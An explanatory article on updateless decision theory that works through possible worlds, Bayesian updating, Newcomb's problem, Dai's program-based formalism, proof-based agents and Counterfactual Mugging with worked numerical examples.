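# Updateless decision theory and its use of many possible worlds

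## Expected utility, possible worlds and updating on evidence

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents (people, or anything else that can deliberate and act) that do not know everything that bears on the outcome. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. An agent that follows UDT ranks its options by what they lead to across many possible worlds, including worlds that its observations have shown it is not in. Under the standard theories, the agent drops those worlds from the calculation.

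### The standard picture

A possible world is a complete way things could be. History might have gone differently; an army that won a battle might have lost it, for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* explains that however things had gone, they would have made up a single all-inclusive situation, and that situation is a world. The actual world is one among many. Each world settles everything, from the laws of physics to the weather in Lima on a given afternoon, including what the agent does. In practice nobody writes out a whole world, so worked examples group worlds by the one or two facts that make a difference.

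Since the agent does not know which world is actual, it spreads its confidence over the candidates. Philosophers call a degree of belief a "credence" and represent it as a number between 0 and 1. Credences over a full set of mutually exclusive candidates should sum to 1. The agent's credences before it receives the evidence are its prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent updates on evidence by first setting to zero its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence, then multiplying the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The factor is the same for every surviving world because the evidence is true in all of them and so gives no reason to favour one over another. A world that was twice as credible as another should therefore stay twice as credible.

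This rule does not determine the prior. Someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, may become more or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on her prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior whose credences obey the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also want the prior to be free of bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

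The other ingredient is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A ranking is not enough because the theory averages utilities, and an average depends on the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holiday destinations to show how to measure these distances. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We then offer her a lottery between the two and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1, but the ratios between the gaps are fixed.

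The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities it might bring, with each world counting in proportion to its credence:

EU(act) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × U(outcome of the act in w)

Expected utility theory tells the agent to pick an act for which this number is highest.

For example, a traveller at a bus stop can wait for the bus or take a taxi. She considers three worlds: the bus is on time, late or cancelled.

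| World | Prior | Utility of waiting | Utility of a taxi | Credence after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus on time | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bus late | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Bus cancelled | 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |

Under her prior credences, waiting has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2 and taking the taxi has 6, so she waits. When the scheduled time passes and no bus has come, her credence in the on-time world falls to 0, and she divides her credences in the other two worlds by 0.5 so that they sum to 1. Waiting now has expected utility 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, while taking the taxi still has 6, so she should take it.

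In the standard picture, one world is actual, and the agent does not know which. Evidence rules out some possible worlds, and the agent chooses using the probability weights of those that remain.

The traveller's decision changed because updating removed the on-time world, the only one in which waiting was the better option. Rescaling the two surviving weights did not affect her choice. If she had left them at 0.3 and 0.2, waiting would have scored 1.2 and the taxi 3. Rescaling multiplies both scores by the same positive number, which never changes their ranking.

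The usual justification for removing it goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* contains the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty. Savage worked with "states", features of the world that the agent does not control, and treated an act as a function that gives an outcome for each state. (Strictly, the three rows above are states rather than complete worlds, which would include the traveller's own act.) One of his axioms is the Sure Thing Principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, it means that an agent comparing two acts can ignore the states in which both have the same result. A choice that the traveller makes on seeing no bus seems to fit the principle exactly, because it changes nothing in a world where the bus came on time. UDT is interesting largely because of strange cases in which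 something in the other world does depend on what the agent would have done in this one.

Savage also proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, then there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One can therefore derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences. People disagree about whether these probabilities must express belief in the ordinary sense.

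The most influential defence of updating is an argument about betting. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.75 and whose credence in its denial is 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She would then have paid $105 for a certain $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the idea from credences held at one time to the way credences change with evidence. Critics reply that a person may refuse the bets simply because she loathes gambling. They also object that losing money is a practical reason, and so the wrong kind of reason for a rule about belief. The second objection has some force, but defenders of UDT cannot consistently press it, because much of the case for UDT also depends on which agents end up better off.

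### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

In the formula for expected utility, the weight on a state may depend on the act, and there is more than one way to understand "depend". A student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. Everyone agrees that she is mistaken, but people disagree about a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

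An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this. When the agent chooses, the predictor has left and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

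Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice now cannot change what is in the box. Let p be her credence that the million is there. One-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. To get this result in general, CDT needs probabilities that track causal influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, set out one way to supply them in 1978. They weight each state by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the motive for CDT as the idea that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one.

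Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. An agent who follows EDT weights each state by its ordinary conditional probability given the act, so she counts the act as evidence about the state even if it has no influence on it. Given that she takes one box, the probability that the opaque box is full is 99%, and her expected payoff is $990,000. Given that she takes both, the probability is 1%, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box.

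One-boxers end up richer, and many people think that is reason enough to one-box. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 had she taken both boxes. They can also point to Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem as a case against EDT. In it, a lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, nearly always gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under standard EDT, the agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she gives up a pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer. (Some refined versions of EDT avoid this result, but they two-box in Newcomb's problem.) Yudkowsky and Soares take the two cases to show that neither theory reliably does best by the agent's own standards.

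The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that comes closer to UDT. A follower of CDT who knew in advance that she would meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box. She can accept this and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake when the time comes. The best plan to make beforehand then differs from the best act to perform later. Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if her best plans and best acts do not differ in this way. A follower of EDT is consistent in Newcomb's problem, but not in cases where she learns something between planning and acting, because she, like a follower of CDT, chooses with her updated credences. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, presents this inconsistency as the fundamental problem that UDT was meant to solve.

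### Where UDT came from

In the summer of 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a website about reasoning, were discussing puzzles of this kind. They often referred to timeless decision theory (TDT), which the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had devised but not published. Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it were determining the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere, such as in a predictor's head. Dai began his post of 13 August by saying that there was little hope of seeing the theory soon, and that he would try to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

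The name "updateless decision theory" came later, as did a clearer view of how Dai's proposal differed from TDT. According to LessWrong's entry, the proposal was something like a guess at TDT, but it treated the consequences of a choice as EDT does, while TDT stayed closer to CDT. Yudkowsky circulated his own write-up of TDT in 2010. When Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory, a descendant of TDT, they listed Dai's post among its forerunners, along with work by David Gauthier, Gary Drescher, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, so the underlying concerns extended beyond LessWrong. Dai framed the question as one of design, asking the reader to take the place of an artificial intelligence's decision algorithm and work out what that algorithm should be.

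Dai's answer differs from the standard picture in two ways. First, the agent has preferences about how things go in many worlds at once, not just in the actual one. Dai treats each world as a program or some other mathematical object. Second, the agent does not rule out any of these worlds after an observation, so it has no need to set the weight of worlds that conflict with it to zero and rescale the rest.

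These possible worlds are not, in general, the branches of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement produces several branches, all real and all obeying the same laws. If a single program could compute all the branches, together they would make up one possible world in Dai's sense. Two of his worlds may differ in their laws as well as their history, and his basic formalism does not require more than one of them to exist. An agent could follow UDT in a universe without quantum mechanics.

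## Worlds as programs that contain the agent's decision

Dai calls the agent's decision algorithm S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that records all of the agent's memories and everything it senses. Its output, Y, is a string that encodes the agent's choice. The agent can read the source code of S, but "run S" doesn't answer how it should choose, because the problem is to work out what S should be. *Towards a New Decision Theory* therefore examines what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than some other string Z.

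### What follows from an output

Dai answers first for programs as pure mathematics, whether or not any machine runs them. Suppose that a program P calls S as a subroutine, passing it the input X and continuing with whatever S returns. Anyone who knows the rest of P can work out how it would run if S returned Y and how it would run if S returned Z. Dai calls the differences between these runs the computational consequences of the choice. An agent that cares how P runs can therefore influence P by choosing an output.

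The choice also has consequences in programs that do not contain S. Suppose P′ calls S′, a procedure with different code that always returns the same output as S for the same input. If S returns Y on X, then so does S′, and P′ runs accordingly. Dai calls these logical consequences. S′ might also match S only partially, by agreeing with it on some inputs or by returning only the first bit of its output. An agent often cannot prove how two pieces of code are related, so Dai assumes it has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that estimates what the agent's output implies. He leaves open how this subroutine works.

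Newcomb's problem shows why logical consequences matter. Suppose the predictor made its forecast by running a copy of S on the same X. The forecast and the choice are then the same calculation done twice, so they must match, just as two correct answers to 17 × 24 must match. On Dai's approach, the agent should therefore count the contents of the opaque box among the consequences of its output, whereas under CDT its choice makes no difference to them.

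Dai treats the physical universe as a world program that calls S, and the program's run represents the whole history of one possible world. (A universe that no program could compute would be some other mathematical object with S embedded in it.) A wish about the universe, such as that a friend recover from an illness, becomes a preference about how the program runs. Dai considers how to translate wishes faithfully into this form an open problem. The problem is hard because a program that computes the motions of particles need not have any line that refers to friends.

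### Several programs, one output

The agent does not know which program corresponds to its universe, and whatever S returns on X goes to every program that calls S with X. A comment under Vladimir Slepnev's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) compares this to a sorting algorithm. If several universes contain a computer that sorts the list 1, 3, 2, then the same computation runs in all of them, and no fact about the computation itself places it in one universe rather than another. The agent's output may improve the outcome in one program and worsen it in another. The agent needs a way to compare the gain with the loss, so Dai gives it preferences over the whole set of candidate programs.

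For example, suppose that an agent who faces Newcomb's two boxes has two candidates for its universe. In P1, the predictor forecasts by running S on X. In P2, the predictor is a fraud who leaves the opaque box empty whatever happens. The agent sees the same boxes and hears the same story in both, so X is the same, and it cannot return one output to P1 and another to P2. If we measure utility in dollars, its options are:

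| Output of S on X | Result in P1 | Result in P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the standard picture, an agent who takes one box does not know whether it will get $1,000,000 or nothing. In Dai's picture, the output "one box" produces $1,000,000 in P1 and nothing in P2. Each row of the table combines the results of one output in both programs, and the agent chooses between these combinations.

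Suppose the agent gives P1 a weight of w and P2 a weight of 1 − w. One-boxing then scores 1,000,000 × w and two-boxing scores 1,000 for any w, so the agent takes one box if w is greater than 0.001. An agent who was almost certain that the predictor was a fraud would take both boxes, so someone's claim to be a predictor is not enough for UDT to recommend one-boxing.

### The formula

A program's execution history is the full record of what happens when it runs. Dai writes E1 for an execution history of P1, E2 for one of P2, and so on. A vector <E1, E2, E3, …> lists one history for each program, and the agent's utility function assigns a number to the whole list.

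Dai's post gives the rule in a few lines of prose. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), restates it more exactly. To build an agent of this kind, one has to specify:

- a sequence of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on;
- a set of inputs that S might receive and a set of outputs that it might return;
- for each program, a set of execution histories that it might have, as far as S or its writers know;
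- a utility function U, which assigns a real number to every vector E = <E1, E2, E3, …>;
- a mathematical intuition M, which takes an input X, an output Y and a vector E, and returns the probability that P1 would have the history E1, P2 the history E2, and so on through the list, if S were to return Y on X.

For any given X and Y, the probabilities that M assigns to the vectors sum to 1. When S receives X, it computes a score for every possible output:

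EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all vectors E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

It then returns the output with the highest score. This is Dai's first version of the theory, UDT1. (His second, UDT1.1, scores whole policies in place of single outputs.)

The formula resembles the one for expected utility, with M in place of the agent's credences. M measures the agent's uncertainty about which vector each output leads to, not how likely each program is to be the agent's universe. If the agent knows its programs completely and they involve no randomness, each output leads to a single vector, and an agent with unlimited reasoning power would give that vector a probability of 1. M spreads probability over several vectors only because the agent's reasoning is limited. In the example, the weights w and 1 − w, which are part of U, represent uncertainty about whether the predictor is a fraud.

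Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in one problem. Suppose the predictor in P1 runs a long, complicated program instead of S, and the agent is 99% confident that this program will match its choice. For the output "one box", M then gives probability 0.99 to the vector <$1,000,000, $0> and 0.01 to <$0, $0>. For "both boxes", it gives 0.99 to <$1,000, $1,000> and 0.01 to <$1,001,000, $1,000>. One-boxing scores 990,000 × w, and two-boxing scores 11,000 × w + 1,000 × (1 − w). The agent takes one box if w is greater than 1/980, or about 0.00102, so a small doubt about the predictor's program changes the threshold very little.

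Dai generally writes as if the agent could inspect the full source code of every program, but McAllister points out that the formalism only requires the agent to know enough about the programs to assign probabilities to their histories. Dai described two parts of the rule as provisional. He assumed that expected utility was the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics until somebody solved that problem, and he had the agent score every output in turn only because this is easy to describe.

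### Preferences that do not divide world by world

The agent with the two boxes valued a vector by taking a weighted sum of what happened in P1 and what happened in P2. Dai's condition for this is that the agent's preferences about one program be independent of what happens in the others. The utility function then has the form:

U(<E1, E2, E3, …>) = the sum, over all programs Pi, of pr(Pi) × ui(Ei)

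Here pr(Pi) is a fixed weight on program Pi, and ui is a utility function that depends only on the history of Pi. McAllister's post *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010) discussed the probabilities that an agent gives to possible worlds. After Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, criticised the post, McAllister added the formula in a footnote and conceded that the post applied only to agents whose utility function has this form. He also said that Dai was interested in more general utility functions but, as far as McAllister knew, had explained what these probabilities mean only for the special case.

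The general case is wider. Suppose an agent wants a library in at least one of two worlds, P1 and P2, and does not mind which, or whether both have one. Here (1, 0) means a library in P1 only, (0, 1) means a library in P2 only, and so on. The agent values (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, and values all three above (0, 0).

Suppose a sum of separate utilities could represent these preferences. Then there would be functions f for P1 and g for P2, with any weights on the worlds already multiplied in, such that the value of (a, b) is f(a) + g(b).

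1. The agent is indifferent between (1, 1) and (1, 0), so f(1) + g(1) = f(1) + g(0). Therefore g(1) = g(0).
2. The agent prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0), so f(0) + g(1) > f(0) + g(0). Therefore g(1) > g(0).

These contradict each other, so no such f and g exist. The proof uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so no change of scale removes the contradiction. A utility function on whole vectors can represent these preferences by assigning 1 to the first three vectors and 0 to the last.

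The library agent also violates Savage's Sure Thing Principle if we treat the two programs as Savage's states. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same result in P1, and so do (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the principle requires the agent to ignore P1 in both comparisons. In P2, each comparison is between a library and no library, so the agent should have the same preference both times. But whether this agent cares about a library in P2 depends on whether P1 has one. Dai's general formalism thus keeps expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics but does not require it for tradeoffs between worlds.

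This can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent can return one of two plans, and the result of each depends on whether a distant digit of pi is even. The agent has not calculated the digit and considers even and odd equally likely. Plan A leads to libraries in both worlds if the digit is even and in neither if it is odd. Plan B leads to a library only in P1 if the digit is even and only in P2 if it is odd. Under either plan, each world has a one-half probability of a library, so any agent whose utility is a sum over worlds is indifferent between the plans. The library agent scores plan A at 0.5 and plan B, which guarantees a library in one world, at 1, so it returns plan B.

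The example also shows why M assigns probabilities to whole vectors. An agent that had only separate probabilities for each program's history could not distinguish the two plans.

A person who believes that only one of the two programs is the real universe, and wants a library in it, will weight each program by how likely it is to be the real one, so her utility function will be a sum. The library agent's preferences make more sense if both worlds exist, or if the agent cares about both as though they did. For example, a person might want Homer's poems to survive somewhere, and care much less about whether they survive in a second place. Dai's formalism permits such preferences but does not require them, and most worked examples of UDT use the sum.

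### How an agent controls a program with no inputs

So far we have compared what would happen if S returned Y with what would happen if it returned Z. But a world program contains the complete code of S, and if S is deterministic, that code and the input X determine its output. Once we substitute the code of S for each call to it, the world program's history follows from its code. It is hard to see how the agent can be said to choose that history, or what it means to ask what would happen if S returned a different output.

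Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, gave a concrete answer in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He imagined two deterministic functions. The function agent() returns a number that encodes an action. The function world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. Neither takes any input, and agent() has access to the source code of both. With 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

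```
def world():
    small = 1000
    big = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return big + small
    return big
```

The first call to agent() is the predictor's forecast, and the second is the choice.

Slepnev's agent searches for mathematical proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". When the search ends, it picks the proved statement with the largest U and returns the corresponding A. In Newcomb's problem the useful proofs are short. Replacing agent() with 2 throughout makes world() return 1,000, while replacing it with 1 makes world() return 1,000,000. The agent can find these proofs without reading its own code, and it returns 1.

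This procedure seems to let the agent prove and act on a conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false. The agent returns only one number, so the "if" part is false for every other number. In standard logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after "then". Suppose the agent returns 1. Then the statement "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns five billion" is true.

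If arithmetic is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because acting on the statement would make its "if" part true. Suppose the agent did find the proof and returned 2 because of it. World() would then have to return five billion. But a short calculation proves that world() returns 1,000 when agent() returns 2, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

A commenter extended the argument to smaller errors. Two different values of U for the same action would imply that the action is impossible. From that impossibility, the agent could prove an arbitrarily large U for the action and act on that proof. Each action therefore appears to have exactly one consequence, as long as the search is long enough to include these extra steps. The agent's action makes the statement it acts on true in the ordinary way.

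For this to work, the agent must not be able to prove what it will do while it still has time to use the proof. Nesov explained why in *Notion of preference in ambient control* (2010). Suppose a consistent agent has proved that it will return 2. It can then prove that returning 1 would bring $100,000, or any other sum, because a statement of the form "if I return 1, then..." is true whenever the agent does not return 1. If that sum is more than it expects from 2, it returns 1. This makes the statement it proved about itself false, which cannot happen in a consistent system. In this model, the agent has options because it lacks a proof about its own output, even though it knows its own code and all of world().

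Slepnev noted that the method deals only with an agent's reasoning about itself. It fails badly if agent A uses it to work out what would happen if agent B acted differently. A's output does not make suppositions about B true, and A may well be able to prove what B does, in which case any false supposition about B implies every statement.

Slepnev's model has one world program, but that program can run several others. For example, it can run P1 and P2 in turn and return w times the first result plus (1 − w) times the second, or return 1 if either contains a library. It still takes no inputs, and the agent searches for proofs about its output as before.

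This use of "possible" differs from Dai's, in which P1 and P2 are two possible worlds. Slepnev's model has one program, and the agent considers several histories for it, all but one of which contradict its code. Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), also calls these imagined histories possible worlds. He argues that the agent can recover them from the code of the actual environment, so a problem statement doesn't have to supply them, and only the actual environment needs a utility. An agent that is unsure which program it is in still needs preferences across programs.

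### Finding where the choice makes a difference

Nesov also warned against judging what an agent influences by where its name appears in the program. He changed Slepnev's program so that the forecast comes from agent2(), a function with different code that always returns the same number as agent(). The name agent() now appears only once, where the agent chooses. An agent that considered varying only that call would treat the forecast as fixed, return 2 as CDT recommends, and end up with $1,000.

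In a third version, world3(action) takes the agent's choice as an explicit input, while agent2() still makes the forecast. The problem is the same, but the mistake is easier to make in this format. *Controlling Constant Programs* recommends replacing the input with agent(), so that the program again takes no inputs, and then working out from scratch how its result depends on the choice. An agent that can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same number will find that returning 1 yields $1,000,000. Nesov called this kind of influence "ambient control" because it operates wherever in a program the agent's output makes a logical difference.

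*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) splits this reasoning between modules. ("ADT" is ambient decision theory, Nesov's name for the study of ambient control.) A "simulator" tries to find the value of a function with no inputs by running it for a limited number of steps. A "correlator" looks for proofs, up to a limited length, that two functions have the same output because their code has a similar structure. The correlator would recognise that agent2() is equivalent to agent().

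A defender of CDT can object that this argument assumes what it should prove. Whoever wrote agent() into the line for the forecast had already decided that the forecast depends on the choice. They could instead have made the forecast a constant, "both boxes". An agent that reads that program takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so the forecast is correct there too. Both programs are consistent with a predictor who turns out to be right, but they differ in what would have happened had the agent chosen differently.

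Part of the objection has a good answer. P2, the program with the constant, describes the world where the predictor is a fraud, so it differs from P1 in how the predictor works. An agent can have evidence about how the predictor works and weight the two programs accordingly. If the predictor runs S, or a program that provably matches S, then P1 is the correct description, and a modeller who uses it assumes nothing about decision theory.

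The answer is weaker for a predictor who studies the agent's habits or past choices. Such a predictor may be right 99% of the time without running anything equivalent to S, and no proof will connect its forecast with the agent's output. The world program's code does not determine whether to hold the forecast fixed when the agent considers a different choice. In Dai's formula, this depends on M, and he did not specify how M works.

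## How an observation affects the choice when no world is eliminated

So far we have kept the input X fixed and compared outputs. But an agent receives different inputs at different times and in different worlds, and it needs to respond to them. Under UDT, the input determines which of its outputs the agent is choosing. If S receives X, the agent is choosing what S returns on X, and it considers the effects of that choice in every world the choice affects.

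In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, when the agent S receives input X, it may work out that some programs never call it with X and do not otherwise depend on its output. S can ignore those programs when it compares its options, although they keep their weight. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a 2024 series that tries to turn UDT into a practical algorithm, describes observations as a way for the agent to locate itself among the possibilities, not as evidence that the others no longer matter.

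Suppose the traveller at the bus stop follows UDT, and the scheduled time passes with no bus. Her input is now "no bus yet". She never receives this input in the on-time world, because there she is already on the bus, with a utility of 10.

| Output on "no bus yet" | On time (0.5) | Late (0.3) | Cancelled (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Take a taxi | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

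She takes the taxi, as she did when she updated. The on-time world is still in the sum, but it adds 5 to both scores, so it cannot affect which is higher.

Despite the name, an updateless agent's choice of act can depend on the evidence. Before the scheduled time, taking a taxi scored 6 and waiting scored 6.2, because a taxi then would have made her miss the bus in the on-time world. Once she has the input "no bus yet", taking a taxi no longer has that effect.

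### Why the two methods usually agree

The same thing happens in a wide class of problems. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts it, universes that the decision cannot affect "only add a constant term". To see what follows, start from McAllister's formula and suppose that the agent's utility is a weighted sum over programs. Let Vi(Y) be the expected utility of program Pi if S returns Y on X, which we get by averaging ui over the histories that Pi might then have. The score of Y is:

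EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all programs Pi, of pr(Pi) × Vi(Y)

1. Let D be the set of programs whose histories depend on what S returns on X. For any program outside D, Vi(Y) is the same number for every Y.
2. Add up the terms for all the programs outside D and call the total C. Then EU_X(Y) = C + the sum, over programs in D, of pr(Pi) × Vi(Y).
3. Let W be the total weight of the programs in D. Dividing each of their weights by W, and multiplying the whole sum by W to compensate, gives EU_X(Y) = C + W × [the sum, over programs in D, of (pr(Pi) / W) × Vi(Y)].
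4. Now suppose that D contains exactly the programs in which the agent observes X. Then pr(Pi) / W is the weight that an updating agent would give to Pi after observing X, and the expression in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of Y.

Neither C nor W depends on Y, and W is positive, so the output with the highest posterior expected utility also has the highest score under UDT. For the traveller, C is 5 and W is 0.5. Her posterior expected utilities were 2.4 for waiting and 6 for the taxi, so the UDT scores are 5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 6.2 for waiting and 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 for the taxi.

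This argument needs two conditions. One is that utilities add across worlds. The agent who wants a library in at least one of P1 and P2 violates it. Suppose a library in either world adds 1 to this agent's utility, and a second library adds nothing. The agent learns that it is in P2, where building a library lowers its utility by 0.1 and nothing it does affects P1. If P1 has a library, the agent gets 0.9 by building and 1 by not building. If P1 has none, it gets 0.9 by building and 0 by not building. The agent therefore needs to consider what happens in P1, and an agent that had dropped P1 from consideration could not tell the two cases apart.

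The other condition is that the worlds that depend on S(X) are exactly those in which the agent observes X. This is slightly stricter than necessary. If the agent observes X in a world where its output makes no difference, that world also adds a constant to the posterior expected utility, which does not affect the choice. A problem arises when a world depends on S(X) but the agent does not observe X in it.

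Both agents must also agree on what each output leads to within a given world. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a possible fraud, the agent's observation eliminates neither program, so updating cannot explain why an agent following UDT may disagree with one following CDT. AlephNeil similarly argues in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) that the standard recipe of updating and then maximising expected utility is not well defined in cases like this until one chooses between CDT and EDT.

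AlephNeil also says that the standard recipe is enough if only chance and the agent's own moves affect the outcome, and the agent does not forget what it has learned. An agent with several moves may have to work backwards from the last one, unless the utility it gets from each move adds up. The recipe can fail if the world contains "telepathic robots", AlephNeil's term for mechanisms whose behaviour depends on what the agent would do in some situation, whether or not the agent ever reaches it.

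### Learning from an urn

Dai used an example from Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* to show that updateless decision theory can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting any back, and before seeing each ball the agent states a probability q that it is red. The agent scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white. These scores are never above zero, and confident mistakes get the lowest scores. To get the best average score, the agent should state the probability it actually assigns to red.

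Each possible world is one order in which the ten balls might come out. There are 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all with equal weight. Only colour matters, so we can group them into 252 colour sequences, which also have equal weight.

Suppose the first ball is red. S receives the input "one red ball" and has to return a prediction q for the second. The 252 sequences fall into these groups:

- In 126 of them the first ball is white, so S never receives this input and q makes no difference.
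- In 56 of them the first two balls are both red, so q contributes log₂ q.
- In 70 of them the first ball is red and the second is white, so q contributes log₂(1 − q).

The average score over all 252 sequences is therefore:

constant + (56 × log₂ q + 70 × log₂(1 − q)) / 252

The constant covers the sequences that start with white and the nine other predictions S makes in each sequence that starts with red. The score is highest where its derivative is zero, so 56 / q = 70 / (1 − q), which gives q = 56/126 = 4/9.

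The ordinary Bayesian answer is 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. Updating, as a comment under Yudkowsky's post describes it, keeps only the 126 sequences that start with red and gives each a probability of 1/126. The second ball is red in 56 of them, so the probability is 56/126, or 4/9. The updateless calculation keeps all 252 sequences and gives the same answer.

The two calculations differ only in the size of the calculated benefit. Predicting 4/9 instead of 1/2 raises the average score by about 0.0089 among the sequences that start with red. The increase is half as large across all the sequences, because those that start with red have half the total weight.

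Dai printed a sample run in which the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The predicted probability of red was 0.5 for the first ball, 0.444 for the second, and 0 for the last three, because no red balls were left. The total score was about −7.98, which is log₂(1/252). With these predictions, every order gets the same total, because the probabilities S gives to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252.

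S can find these predictions by deduction, but Dai also suggests a method that uses no Bayesian reasoning. S could generate many random functions from histories of draws to predictions and calculate the average score of each. The best of them would probably be close to the optimum.

What the agent learns from a red ball depends on its prior. The comments under Yudkowsky's post discuss other priors that also make the first ball red with probability 1/2. One follows Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of red after R red balls and W white ones is (R + 1) / (R + W + 2), so the best prediction after one red ball is 2/3. Another gives equal weight to all 1,024 sequences of ten colours, including those with more than five red balls. Under that prior the best prediction is always 1/2, and even an agent that updated perfectly would learn nothing from the draws. In each case a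 UDT agent makes the same predictions as one that updates, so not updating doesn't reduce its ability to learn in problems of this kind.

### Counterfactual Mugging

The best-known problem in which the two methods disagree comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 19 March 2009, about five months before Dai's post. According to a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already reported a version by Josh Von Korff, in which a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day.

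Omega, a being that is completely honest and very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. (Nesov has the sides of the coin the other way round.)

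Dai writes the problem as a program that takes the result of the toss as its input. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The two possible worlds are P("heads") and P("tails"), each with a weight of 0.5. If the prediction is always correct and utility equals dollars, the options are:

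| Output of S on "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 |

The agent pays. Its advantage over an agent that refuses is 4,950, the figure Nesov got by averaging a $100 loss and a $10,000 gain.

An updating agent refuses, whether it follows CDT or EDT. It has seen heads, so it sets the weight of the tails world to zero and compares a balance of 0 with a balance of 100.

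Utilities still add across the two worlds, so the first condition holds. The second fails because both worlds depend on what S returns on "heads", although the agent observes heads only in the heads world. In the tails world the balance is 10,100 if the agent would pay and 100 if it would not, so this world no longer adds the same amount to both scores. If the agent eliminates the tails world after observing heads, it has no reason left to pay.

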